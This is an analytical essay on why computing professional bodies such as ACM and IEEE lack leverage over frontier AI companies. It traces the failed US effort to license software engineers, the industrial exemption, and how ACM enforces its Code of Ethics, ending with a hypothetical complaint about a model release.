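# Why computing professional bodies have little leverage over frontier AI companies

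## What a professional body is and what gives it leverage

A professional body is a membership organisation for an occupation. It may set standards for the work, publish research, certify people as competent or discipline its members, and the larger bodies do several of these things. Medicine, law, engineering, accountancy and computing all have such bodies. The computing bodies write codes of ethics, run conferences and speak for the field in public. They have little say over the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can usually disregard them with few consequences.

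### The bodies and the companies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for people who study or work in computing. It had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, and sponsors about 250 conferences and workshops a year, according to *New role*, a post by Tom Crick, who became ACM's Secretary/Treasurer in July 2026. IEEE, originally the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is several times larger because it covers electrical engineering as well as computing. It reports over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. Its computing arm, the IEEE Computer Society, turned 80 in 2026 and lists 302 active technical standards and 182 conferences on its page *Join the Largest Global Community in Computing*.

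The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a more specialised nonprofit scientific society, founded in 1979. It runs an annual AI conference, publishes proceedings and a magazine, and awards grants. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the British body. Its royal charter sets out its purposes, and BCS's *Who we are* reports over 70,000 members in 150 countries.

Frontier companies are those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's SB 53 defines a similar category, the "frontier developer", as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than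 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Frontier AI companies have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are firms. In 2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ACM's Code of Ethics applies to individual members, so a Google engineer who joins ACM accepts the Code, but this does not commit Google to anything.

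### What a body can withhold

Leverage is the power to change what a company does by withholding something it needs. It is narrower than influence. A professional body can publish a report, advise a legislature or change an engineer's mind, and any of these may eventually alter a company's conduct, but the company can ignore them without losing anything it needs. A professional body might in principle withhold six things, which differ greatly in strength: the right to practise, a title, membership, publication, expert labour and public endorsement.

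The right to practise is the strongest source of leverage, and it depends on a practice restriction, a law that lets only licensed people do certain work. American statutes usually call this licensing. Under Vermont's definition, a typical one given in Justia's *2020 Vermont Statutes* (2020), a licence grants "the right to perform prescribed professional or occupational tasks", and practising without one is unlawful.

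In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors, and a tribunal can erase a doctor from it in the most serious cases. The doctor's public entry then records that they "may not practise as a doctor in the UK", and they must wait five years before applying to return.

A software engineer expelled by ACM faces no comparable consequence. Expulsion is the heaviest penalty in ACM's procedure for enforcing its Code of Ethics, which also provides for letters of admonishment, suspension, and bans from conferences, volunteering or ACM publications. None of these penalties stops an engineer from working, and no law requires an employer to act on an expulsion.

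The GMC is a statutory regulator, so its power comes from legislation rather than from how well doctors have organised themselves. The government guidance *UK regulated professions and their regulators* explains that British law treats a regulator as a person with functions under legislation. ACM therefore could not vote itself the GMC's powers. A legislature would have to create them, and it might well give them to a public board instead.

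A protected title is a weaker arrangement, in which anyone may do the work but only registered people may use the title. The UK government's *Check which professions are regulated in the UK* gives "architect" as an example of a title that may require certain qualifications. Chartered Engineer is another such title. BCS also has a title it can withhold, as it describes itself in TechSPARK's *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT* as the regulatory body for Chartered IT Professional registration. How much losing a title matters depends on who asks for it. The Engineering Council's *Celebrating trusted professionals during Chartered Week 2026* (2026) calls chartered status a "recognised hallmark of trust", which is a claim about reputation. If neither a frontier company nor its customers ask whether staff are chartered, the company loses nothing when a body withdraws the title.

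Certification is even weaker, at least as ACM uses the word. ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, describes it as "a statement by a recognized authority that a person is competent in an area", and people without it can still legally do the work.

The terms for occupational regulation can mislead. Vermont's statute uses "certification" for a protected title, since it makes it unlawful for an uncertified person to use the title. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that some American occupations with "certified" in their names require a licence. The British term "regulated profession" covers both practice restrictions and protected titles, so a profession can be regulated in law even if outsiders may do its work.

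In practice the categories blend into one another. Lester (2025), in *Professional (self-)regulation and qualified status in the UK*, describes a range from "rules for joining the club" to a legally required licence to practise. He sees no clear evidence that independent regulators do better than self-regulation, which is a good reason not to assume that every occupation needs a licence. But this tells us little about professions' power over employers, which is clearly greater where a licence is required. Licensing restricts individuals, but it also limits whom an employer can use as a substitute. If a doctor refuses to do something unsafe, the hospital cannot bring in an unlicensed person to do it, and every licensed replacement answers to the same regulator.

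Every professional body controls its own membership, so its natural sanction is expulsion. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that associations adopted codes either to establish themselves as professions or to regulate their members and so convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. Expulsion has real force where the public has accepted self-regulation and the law requires membership to work in the field. The law has no such requirement in computing. A 2023 draft ACM policy, which *Communications of the ACM* printed for comment, defines a sanction as restrictions on how a person "interacts with ACM", or other actions that affect how others interact with that person. Restrictions of the first kind have no effect on someone who doesn't want to deal with ACM.

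Publication matters more to researchers, whose careers depend partly on where their papers appear. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) sets a ban of one year for a moderate violation, two years for a significant one and five for a severe one. The ban covers every ACM journal, conference, magazine and book, and it blocks papers already accepted as well as new submissions. In severe cases ACM also notifies the researcher's employer. These penalties are for publishing offences such as plagiarism, falsified data, undisclosed conflicts of interest and abuse of peer review. A researcher who helped to build a dangerous system and described it honestly would not have committed any of them. ACM could write a new rule, but authors could still publish elsewhere, and a company that did not want to publish would lose nothing.

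Expert labour is a less clear source of leverage. Professional bodies rely on volunteers to review papers, edit journals and draft technical standards, and companies that use those journals or standards have some interest in that work continuing. A body could direct its volunteers away from a project that a company wanted, but it has no such control over their paid work. ACM cannot call its members out on strike, and its code of ethics does not commit them to refuse the same task at the same time. ACM's publication bans also cover reviewing and editorial posts, so ACM loses volunteer labour when it imposes them.

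The remaining source of leverage is public endorsement, the body's willingness to vouch for a person, product or practice. ACM opposed licensing software engineers partly because it thought a licence would be taken as an authoritative promise of reliable software, and its Council judged the field "too immature to give such assurances". Endorsement could matter again in AI assurance, which uses audits, testing or certification to check whether an AI system or its developer meets stated requirements. A body that certified AI auditors could refuse certificates to careless ones, but frontier companies would need to care only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required a certified auditor.

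### Five explanations

The most obvious explanation for the computing bodies' weakness is legal. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a licence to develop AI, so a professional body cannot stop people from doing that work by expelling them. If this is the main obstacle, recruiting more members would do little, and the remedy would have to come from legislatures. Even then, a licensing law could miss most of the people it was meant for if it included something like the industrial exemption, a rule in many US states that lets engineers work in-house for a manufacturer without a licence.

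Low membership is a weakness that a professional body could, in principle, fix itself. But the headline totals don't show how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic belong, because ACM and IEEE draw members worldwide from all of computing and, in IEEE's case, electrical engineering. IEEE has been growing, and its president wrote in December 2025 that membership had passed 500,000 for the first time that year (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE Computer Society advertises "375,000+ community members", which may include people who don't pay dues. The more relevant figure is the share of members among the staff a frontier company would struggle to replace, and even a high share would give a body leverage only if those members minded being expelled.

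Researchers may also care a great deal about their standing among their peers but tie it to a conference instead of a society. The usual example in machine learning is NeurIPS, a large annual conference that has its own foundation and belongs to neither ACM nor IEEE. If this explanation is right, control over publication does give leverage, but it belongs to conferences outside the professional bodies, and those conferences should be able to get things from companies that professional bodies cannot. AAAI fits this explanation a little less well, since it is a membership society that runs a well-known AI conference.

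Employer control of work is a separate issue from membership. The company assigns the tasks, pays the salary, decides who sees what information and can dismiss people who refuse. An engineer who follows a code of ethics against the employer's wishes bears the consequences personally unless the body or the law offers some protection. This could be true even if every engineer at the company belonged to ACM and took its Code seriously, so low membership is not evidence for or against it.

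The last explanation is the scale at which companies make frontier decisions. Professional discipline suits work in which an identifiable person makes a judgement and answers for it, as a surgeon does when operating or a structural engineer does when signing a drawing. A few executives and directors decide whether to train or release a frontier model, drawing on the work of many people, none of whom has to sign anything as a professional. SB 53 likewise places its duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents on the developer, not on the engineers it employs. If scale is the real difficulty, licensing individual engineers might disappoint even its supporters, because the people with the final say may not be engineers.

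All five could be true together, which makes them hard to test one at a time. A body that overcame one obstacle might still be blocked by another. A licensing law, for instance, would remove the legal obstacle without changing the executives' position. So it helps to look in each case for the obstacle that would have remained if the others had been removed.

### The test for each case

Each case in the following sections therefore faces the same three questions. What could the body withhold? From whom? Would the company feel it?

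If ACM imposed its five-year publication ban on a researcher at a frontier company, that one person would lose access to all ACM venues. The ban would affect the company only if it needed the researcher's work to appear at an ACM venue and could not publish it elsewhere, or if the researcher valued ACM enough to leave the company or press it to change course. A state that withdrew the company's permission to sell a product would affect it directly.

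The loss a professional body can impose on a company is usually a matter of degree, and the company may accept a loss it notices, as companies do with fines. The body has leverage only where the company would lose more by refusing than by giving way.

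## The attempt to license software engineers in the United States, 1993–2019

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board became the first in the United States to add software engineering to the fields it licenses. Computing's professional bodies disagreed about whether their field should have a legal licence. The IEEE Computer Society helped to create one, while ACM opposed it and in 2000 left the committee that the two bodies ran together. A licensing exam opened in 2013 and closed in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. Even a popular exam would have changed little at large software companies, because American engineering law exempts most of their engineers from licensing.

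### The joint committee and the request from Texas

Each state licenses engineers through its own board. A licence holder may use the title Professional Engineer (PE) and sell engineering services to the public. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the usual route: an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour general exam called the Fundamentals of Engineering, four years of experience, a second exam on engineering practice, and recommendations from licensed engineers. Most states issue a single licence for every branch of engineering and leave engineers to judge which jobs they are competent to do. A board can fine engineers who misjudge this or revoke their licences.

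In 1993 ACM and the Computer Society set up a joint steering committee "for the Establishment of Software Engineering as a Profession", an aim broader than licensing. The committee started projects to write down the field's body of knowledge, recommend a university curriculum and draft a code of ethics. In 1998 a permanent body, the Software Engineering Coordinating Committee, took over the work. This history comes from *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002). White was then ACM's chief executive and Simons a former president.

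Texas had a narrower concern, which was the use of the word "engineer". Since 1937 the state had required a licence for anyone who used it as a professional title, and by the 1990s software companies were handing out titles such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer". The Texas board began to consider licensing software engineers in 1997. Some of its members assumed that the field was a branch of electrical engineering, so the board's critics in computing had reason to fear that electrical engineers would write the rules. After talks with the state's computing community, the board appointed an advisory committee that included Dennis Frailey, co-chair of the joint steering committee. The advisory committee had considerable influence on the definition of software engineering that the board adopted, which covered information and financial systems as well as software inside machines.

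The board then asked ACM and the Computer Society to help set the criteria for a licensing exam. Both agreed at first, but in March 1999 ACM appointed an advisory panel on the question. That May, ACM's governing Council passed a motion opposing the licensing of software engineers "at this time". The Council called licensing premature and doubted that it would improve software.

ACM stopped work on the exam and asked the Texas board to take ACM's name off its website, according to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column defending the decision in ACM's magazine. ACM stayed on the coordinating committee, where it expected to keep working on the body of knowledge. It also set up two task forces, one to review that body of knowledge and the other, under John Knight and Nancy Leveson, to study safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people.

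A year later the Council concluded that the coordinating committee was mainly serving the Texas request. In a June 2000 motion, it called the committee's licensing efforts "misguided" and directed ACM to withdraw. The Council said it still wanted to work with the Computer Society on other ways to build up the profession, but the disagreement over licensing had ended seven years of joint committee work.

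### Why ACM refused

ACM objected mainly that not enough was known to license software engineers. Its panel asked representatives of the Texas board why they wanted to do so, and they replied, "To assure the public safety." Taking this literally, the panel asked whether any test could show that the person who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public, and agreed that nobody knew how to devise one. An engineer can check a building's design against a building code, but software had no equivalent.

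The Council therefore feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee. Even so, the panel had split over whether ACM should take part. A minority thought that states were bound to license software engineers eventually and that ACM would do better to help them do it well. The majority, whose view the Council accepted, thought that ACM's help would look like approval and give people a false sense of safety.

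Another difficulty was that a state could license a software engineer only as a PE, which meant the candidate had to take the general engineering exam. That exam tested fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which White and Simons considered outside the scope of software engineering and a distraction from more relevant study. Knight and Leveson noted that the examiners offered a specialist paper only in subjects with at least 100 accredited university departments, and knew of no accredited undergraduate degree in software engineering in the United States. The examiners usually took three years to revise an exam. They had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges to subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could measure skill with safety-critical systems.

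Some of the Council's motives were political. Engineering regulators in Canada had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. Several Council members suspected that bodies funded by licensing and accreditation fees saw software engineers as a growth area because fewer people were entering traditional branches of engineering.

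Knight and Leveson's task force also considered liability. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because they belonged to no licensed profession. A licence would expose them to such claims, and in some professions insurance cost as much as $50,000 a year. Over time, juries and insurers might decide what counted as good software practice. These were reasonable concerns for an association of practitioners, but they leave out a benefit of liability. Engineers who are personally liable for a bad design have a reason to refuse to approve it that their employers can understand.

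White and Simons denied that ACM was holding the field back. ACM wanted a "true IT profession", wider than software engineering, and held that a field can be a profession without licensing. That is right if a profession is a body of people with shared knowledge and standards, and computing is a profession by that definition. But a profession without licensing can't stop anyone from working in it, so ACM's choice gave up any prospect of the power that a medical regulator has over doctors.

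### The case for a licence

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought ACM was wrong to demand a guarantee. A college degree guarantees nothing, he pointed out, and neither does a mathematical proof that a program is correct, yet people rightly value both. Medical licensing has not eliminated incompetent doctors, but it "certainly improves the odds". He expected licensing to push the field to codify its knowledge, and to make it less likely that unqualified people would build systems on which public health and safety depend. It would also give customers a legal basis for redress and practitioners an accepted standard with which to defend themselves. This answers the Council's main argument well, because no licensed profession could pass the test that ACM's panel set for software.

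Frailey was less confident about what licensing would do in practice, and admitted he was still struggling with the pros and cons. His firmest argument was that legislatures control licensing, so if computing people stayed away, others would shape the rules. He described a state whose senate had passed a bill letting trade schools award engineering degrees, including in software engineering, after hearing mainly from a trade school lobbyist. The bill died in the other chamber. The Texas board's change of mind about electrical engineering supports his argument, since it came after computing people had got involved.

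The Computer Society stayed in the licensing effort. In 2007 it joined a consortium with IEEE-USA (IEEE's American policy arm), the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers of every discipline. The consortium tried to persuade NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams for the state boards, to create an exam for software. Under rules that NCEES had adopted in 2002, a new exam needed letters of support from ten state boards, and the consortium obtained them. NSPE argued that software engineers design critical systems such as emergency dispatch and power grids, and that states should therefore regulate them as they do other engineers.

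NSPE also cited a Computer Society survey in which nearly 63 per cent of software engineers agreed that those whose work affects public health, safety or welfare should have a licence. Almost 62 per cent supported creating one through NCEES. The figures show that not everyone in the field shared the ACM Council's opposition. But respondents could agree that some software engineers should have a licence without intending to get one themselves, and few sought one once the exam was available.

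The engineers' societies could also appeal to history, because states had often passed engineering laws after a disaster. Warden (2026) still makes this argument, now about AI, in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, citing California, which began to license civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. Structural engineers are personally accountable for the plans they stamp, and Warden thinks that people who deploy dangerous code should be similarly accountable.

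### The exam

NCEES held the first software engineering exam in April 2013. Twelve people sat it and six passed. Early in 2018 NCEES announced that it would drop the exam. By then, 81 candidates had taken it over five annual sittings, and only 19 people had registered for the sixth, in April 2018. The last sitting took place in April 2019.

NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the first-time candidates at several of the exams that NCEES held once a year:

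| Exam, April 2017 | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

Far more people worked in software engineering than in naval architecture, so the exam's problem was not a shortage of potential candidates.

The general exam kept some software engineers away. When the software exam opened, the general exam had 120 morning questions on subjects that included chemistry and thermodynamics. In the afternoon, software engineers took the same paper as electrical engineers, which covered circuits, electromagnetics and computer systems, among other subjects. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who sat on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, wrote that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for this exam. Tim Miller,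 who ran exams at NCEES, told NSPE that software graduates who never took the general exam would probably never take the specialist one.

But early results in Texas suggest that removing the exams would not have produced many licensed software engineers. Until 2006 the state licensed software engineers without any exam if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. In May 2002, four years after the scheme began, the board's website listed 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software. The route excluded younger engineers, and applicants needed more endorsements than usual and faced closer review by the board, but 44 is still a tiny number for a state with so many software developers.

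Most software engineers had no use for the licence. Miller said that "if the boards aren't regulating" the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam." Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, had found much the same in Texas a decade before the exam opened. None of their students had asked about licensing in four years, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them that it was "basically invisible" there. Kennedy and Vardi were already sceptical of licensing and relied on their own contacts at one university, but the exam figures later supported their account. The only effect they reported at Rice was that the university had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

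Supporters of licensing had expected the law to create demand for it. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante predicted that at least ten states would require certain software engineers to hold a licence by 2013, and that probably all states would within a few years. By 2014, by his count, 40 did. That year, in *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014), he urged professional organisations to lead the discussion. He also expected that only a very small percentage of software professionals would ever need a licence, which explains how 40 states could have a requirement while only 15 newcomers took an exam in a year. The requirement applied mainly to people who sold engineering services directly to the public, and most software engineers work for companies that sell products.

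### The industrial exemption

Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, repeats a common account that legislators conceded the industrial exemption to industry to get engineering laws passed. By 1950 every state and territory had such a law. Legislators have often widened the exemption since. NSPE, which Golden then directed, has a standing policy of phasing it out, and he reports "stiff resistance" to every attempt.

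One argument for the exemption is that a licence protects customers who can't judge an expert's competence, such as a family hiring someone to design a house. A large company can judge the engineers it hires, or at least has the money to find out. Kennedy and Vardi made this point about software consultants, most of whom sell to corporations that can tell "professionals and charlatans" apart. But this argument covers only the employer's interests. People injured by a faulty product did not choose its engineers and had no chance to check their qualifications.

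Knight and Leveson concluded that "virtually everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software" would be exempt from licensing because they work for companies or government agencies. Consultants and teachers would need a licence. *Not Now, Not Like This* cited this exemption against the Texas scheme, arguing that the scheme would have little effect on safety if it left out the people who wrote dangerous software.

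Texas once had a narrower exemption. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 277*, passed in 2003, replaced wording that exempted a company's full-time employee only if the employee had neither "the final authority to approve" nor the ultimate responsibility for engineering designs that the company would make available to the public. Read literally, the old wording might have required the person who approved a software product for sale to have a licence, if the work counted as engineering. ACM's column had described the scheme as covering only consultants, so the board may never have applied the condition to software companies.

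The 2003 law removed it. The exemption now covers a company's own activities, as well as those of its staff, in researching, developing, designing and producing its products. The legislature also defined those products to include "computer software". This explicitly exempted the companies that employed most software engineers, five years after Texas began to license the profession.

Some firms interpreted the exemption even more broadly. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014) records a complaint about engineering consultancies in South Texas. Many of them apparently believed they needed no licensed engineers as long as their clients were industrial companies.

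### Would a licence have reached a frontier company?

Even if ACM had supported the licence in 1999, NCEES had dropped thermodynamics for software candidates, and thousands of people had passed the exam, an engineer training models at OpenAI or Anthropic today would still not need a licence.

Both companies, like Google, have their headquarters in California. The *California Business and Professions Code* (2009) requires a licence to practise only civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. The legislature could add software to the list, but *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts manufacturing, "research and development" and other industrial corporations from most of the engineering law when the work is connected with their own products, systems or services. The exemption does not cover civil engineering. The section also counts consultants, temporary staff and contract workers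 as employees, so a frontier company would not need to use licensed people even for work that it contracted out.

The result in Texas would be similar. The *Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts the design of software products, as the 2003 law provided, and separately exempts qualified scientists who do research in the physical or natural sciences. Machine learning may not count as a natural science, but the product exemption is so wide that a company would hardly need the research exemption.

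Some engineers would presumably obtain a licence voluntarily, much as engineers in Britain can register for a title. A state board could then revoke the licence for incompetent work. The engineer would lose the title and the right to sell engineering services to the public, but could keep the same job under the exemption, so the employer would lose nothing.

ACM could withhold its members' expertise and its name. It withheld both from the Texas board, but the exam went ahead with help from other societies. No software company needed ACM's expertise or its name. Even if ACM had stayed, the power to revoke a licence would have belonged to the state board. By withdrawing in 1999, ACM gave up some influence over the content of an exam but very little leverage over companies.

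In the longer run, a few thousand licensed software engineers would have had an interest in narrowing the industrial exemption, and they might have lobbied to do so, as NSPE does. But NSPE, which reports more than 45,000 members, has not ended the exemption even for older branches of engineering, where licences are far more common. Knight and Leveson reported that about 40 per cent of civil engineers and 10 per cent of electrical engineers were licensed in 2001.

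### What a law would have to contain

In other industries, federal regulators have got around the exemption by requiring licensed engineers for particular pieces of work, while leaving state law unchanged. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department's offshore safety bureau wrote rules under which a licensed engineer must review and certify certain changes to a well's cement and casing. An oil company can't lawfully make those changes without the engineer's certificate. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules requiring licensed engineers for some work on landfills and on oil and gas emissions. Golden counts all these rules as victories for NSPE.

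A law that bound frontier companies could copy this method. It would first name an act, such as releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as California's SB 53 does when it defines a frontier developer. Only the person who approves that act would need a licence. This avoids a problem raised by Knight and Leveson, who could not see where a licensing rule for software would stop and asked whether it would cover testers, project managers, or even someone who uses a spreadsheet. American building law already works this way, with one licensed engineer authorising a design to which any number of people have contributed.

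The law would also have to explicitly override the industrial exemption for employees, contractors and affiliated companies. Otherwise a company could move the approval to a part of its business that was still exempt. The law would also have to penalise the company, as well as the individual, for going ahead without a signature. If only the engineer were punished, the company could replace anyone who became unwilling to take the risk.

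A licensed software engineer would need the power to block a release. NSPE cites two disasters to show why licensing matters: Deepwater Horizon, where the exemption meant the law did not require licensed engineers, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where people who were not engineers overruled engineering judgement. Deepwater Horizon does not show that a licensed engineer would have prevented the explosion. Challenger is a better guide to what a law needs, because its engineers already had the relevant knowledge but could not stop the launch. An engineer's signature protects the public only if the launch or software release cannot lawfully go ahead without it, and if the engineer has access to the evidence and some protection against dismissal for refusing to sign.

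ACM's 1999 objection would still apply. An engineer who signs a bridge design can check it against published codes, and a law on AI would need a comparable standard. Without one, an engineer's signature on a model might certify only that the company had followed a procedure. A legislature could accept that, as long as nobody mistook the signature for a finding that the model was safe.

A professional engineer must hold a licence in each state where the law requires one. Knight and Leveson thought this unworkable for software that companies write in several states and sell nationwide. A state could avoid most of the difficulty by regulating what a company offers to customers there, wherever its engineers work, or Congress could set a single national rule.

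Texas law already provides a basis for such a requirement. The section that exempts companies also lets the board require, by rule, that a licensed engineer design and seal "certain manufactured products" if this is necessary for public health, safety or welfare. Since the section counts software as a product, the board could apparently make such a rule for software. Applying one to a frontier model would be a bold use of the power, and a company would probably challenge it in court. The power also extends only to products that reach the public, so it would not cover a model used solely within a company's own business.

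Even a complete licensing law might give a professional body less leverage than the law's supporters expect. The state board would issue the licences, and ACM or the Computer Society might only write the exam or the standard. Leverage would also depend on the number of licence holders. If only a few people could sign off a release, one refusal could delay it for weeks. But engineering exams aim at what Knight and Leveson call "minimal competence", because the public will not accept a licence that shuts large numbers of people out of an occupation where employers are short of staff. Such an exam could license thousands of people, and a company refused by one could ask another.

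## The ACM Code of Ethics and what happens to a member who breaks it

ACM opposed licensing software engineers, but it had been asking its members to follow a code of ethics for decades. It introduced its first code in 1966, according to its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*. The current version, the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, dates from June 2018 and replaced one from 1992. Its principles on risky systems are demanding enough that a member could plausibly break them by releasing an AI model. ACM could then expel that member, but it has no procedure for acting against the company.

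### What the Code requires

The ACM Code of Ethics (ACM, 2018) is meant to guide all computing professionals, including students and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". ACM requires only its own members to commit to the Code, and it can discipline members who violate it.

The Code puts the public good first. Members should use their skills to benefit society and, when people's interests conflict, give priority to those who are less advantaged. These principles are broad enough to allow very different kinds of work. During the drafting, a government weapons designer asked whether the job itself violated the Code. The drafters then changed the wording to clarify that systems must be "consistent with the public good", according to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. People who build frontier models could defend their work in the same terms.

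Principle 1.2 is to avoid harm, which ACM defines as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Members who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as possible, and those who cause it deliberately must be able to justify it. Members must also report signs that a system might be dangerous. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, although ACM warns that careless reports can also cause harm.

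Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code requires members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Frontier models meet this condition, since their developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it. But a company that keeps testing and monitoring a model after release can claim to be following the principle.

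Under the Code, members should follow their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason to break them, and must accept responsibility if they do. They should keep confidences, but may disclose evidence of a crime or a breach of the Code to "appropriate authorities". When members decide whether to take on an assignment, their own ethical judgement "should be the final guide". Leaders have a heightened responsibility to uphold these principles, and must take special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure.

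AAAI adopted its own code in January 2019. It adapted ACM's text, mostly by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional", and kept the passage on unpredictable risks unchanged. It loosened ACM's privacy rule, which lets members use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, to require only that members comply with the applicable law. AAAI's Executive Council can suspend or expel a member who breaks the code.

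AAAI's rules cover companies only at its events. AAAI's *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019) applies to sponsors "in their participation in AAAI events". AAAI could therefore remove a sponsor if its staff harassed people at its stand, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

### How ACM handles a complaint

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics handles complaints about breaches of the Code. The August 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedures requires the person complaining to name the provisions that a member has allegedly broken and describe the facts in as much detail as possible, normally within 180 days. The committee's chair can reject a complaint at his or her sole discretion. The chair and ACM's chief executive can also decline a case in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", or one already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation.

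If the chair accepts the complaint, ACM staff or committee members interview people, read the documents they are given and, if necessary, consult experts who belong to ACM. ACM aims to finish this inquiry within six months. The chair then decides whether the member has broken the Code and, if so, recommends a penalty. Possible penalties include counselling and community service, as well as expulsion and the others already described.

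A member who disputes the penalty can have a hearing before ACM's Council, or before three Council members chosen at random if the chair offers this and the member agrees. The Council votes by secret ballot, first on whether a violation more likely than not occurred and then on the penalty. Each decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. The 2022 procedures sent appeals to ACM's president, but ACM now has an appeals committee, whose decision is final.

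These rules protect the accused well, which matters because an accusation can ruin a career and a professional body can make mistakes. But the rules also mean that ACM needs a great deal of evidence and agreement to impose a penalty that doesn't stop anyone from working. ACM also has legal reasons for caution. When it considered disclosing more about its cases, a law firm warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", Communications of the ACM reported in 2023.

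### The sanctions that ACM has made public

According to the same article, ACM had received five to ten complaints a year under the Code since 2018, of which two to five were within the Code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM had tens of thousands of members at the time, so either very few of them broke the Code or few people thought it worth complaining. ACM received many more complaints about publications. The article estimated about 100 a year, although ACM's later figures show no more than 82 in any financial year from 2017 to 2025.

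ACM normally keeps cases under the Code confidential. In 2021 its Council made an exception after voting unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. ACM found that he had repeatedly interfered with peer review. In one case, he shared the reviewers' names and scores with his graduate student, asked the student to draft favourable reviews and passed them to reviewers, two of whom posted them. ACM also found that he had coerced the student into publishing the paper after the student raised concerns that it contained incorrect or falsified results. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ACM also barred him from publishing with it until 2036.

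The penalties that ACM describes without naming the offenders are for similar conduct. Of the 82 publication complaints it received in its 2025 financial year, 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review. The longest ban among ACM's published examples, 25 years, went to the main offender in a group of conference organisers who had added citations of their own work to other people's papers. The scheme affected more than 100 papers.

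ACM doesn't appear to have announced a sanction against anyone for building or releasing a harmful system. It may have imposed one in private, but a private sanction can't deter members who never hear about it. ACM is better placed to act on research misconduct, because it runs the conferences and journals where the misconduct takes place and so has the records, a clear standard and an obvious interest in acting. When a company releases a product, ACM has none of the records and a much vaguer standard.

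ACM also enforces its penalties only within its own activities. It keeps a confidential database of people under sanction, which organisers can check before they appoint a volunteer, but employers cannot. An organiser who finds a match has to wait for ACM's staff, and never learns what the person did or how long the ban lasts. SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human–computer interaction, described how it would use the database for event registrations, papers, committee posts and awards.

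### A complaint about a frontier model

Suppose a manager at a frontier company belongs to ACM and approves the release of a new model. A colleague thinks she has broken Principle 2.5 because the company doesn't understand the model's risks well enough. He raises this with her, as the Code advises, and she disagrees. He then complains to ACM.

ACM can consider a complaint against the manager only because she is a member. Her colleague needs evidence, and most of it will be in confidential test results. The Code lets him disclose such evidence to "appropriate authorities", but a court would be more likely to enforce his employment contract than ACM's Code. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers when they report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people within the company who can investigate. It does not protect reports to a professional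 body. The colleague might therefore be safer reporting to the government than to ACM.

The chair could decline the complaint immediately, because the company has a more substantial interest in its own release than ACM does. If the chair accepted it, ACM would have no legal power to make the company hand over documents or let its staff speak. The investigators would have to rely on the manager's account and whatever the colleague had risked sending.

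The manager would have a good defence. The company tested the model before release and is still monitoring it, which is arguably what Principle 2.5 requires when risks are hard to predict. She could add that she approved the release on other people's advice and that the chief executive could have stopped it. Expelling her after a full hearing would require three-quarters of the Council to reject this defence without having seen most of the evidence.

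Suppose they do. The inquiry, hearing and appeal might well take most of a year, and the company could have released a newer model by then. The manager loses her ACM membership and perhaps her right to publish with ACM or attend its conferences, but she keeps her job, salary and authority to approve the next release. Under the disclosure policy ACM drafted in 2023, it could have told her employer about the decision, but her employer already knew what she had done because she did it on the company's behalf.

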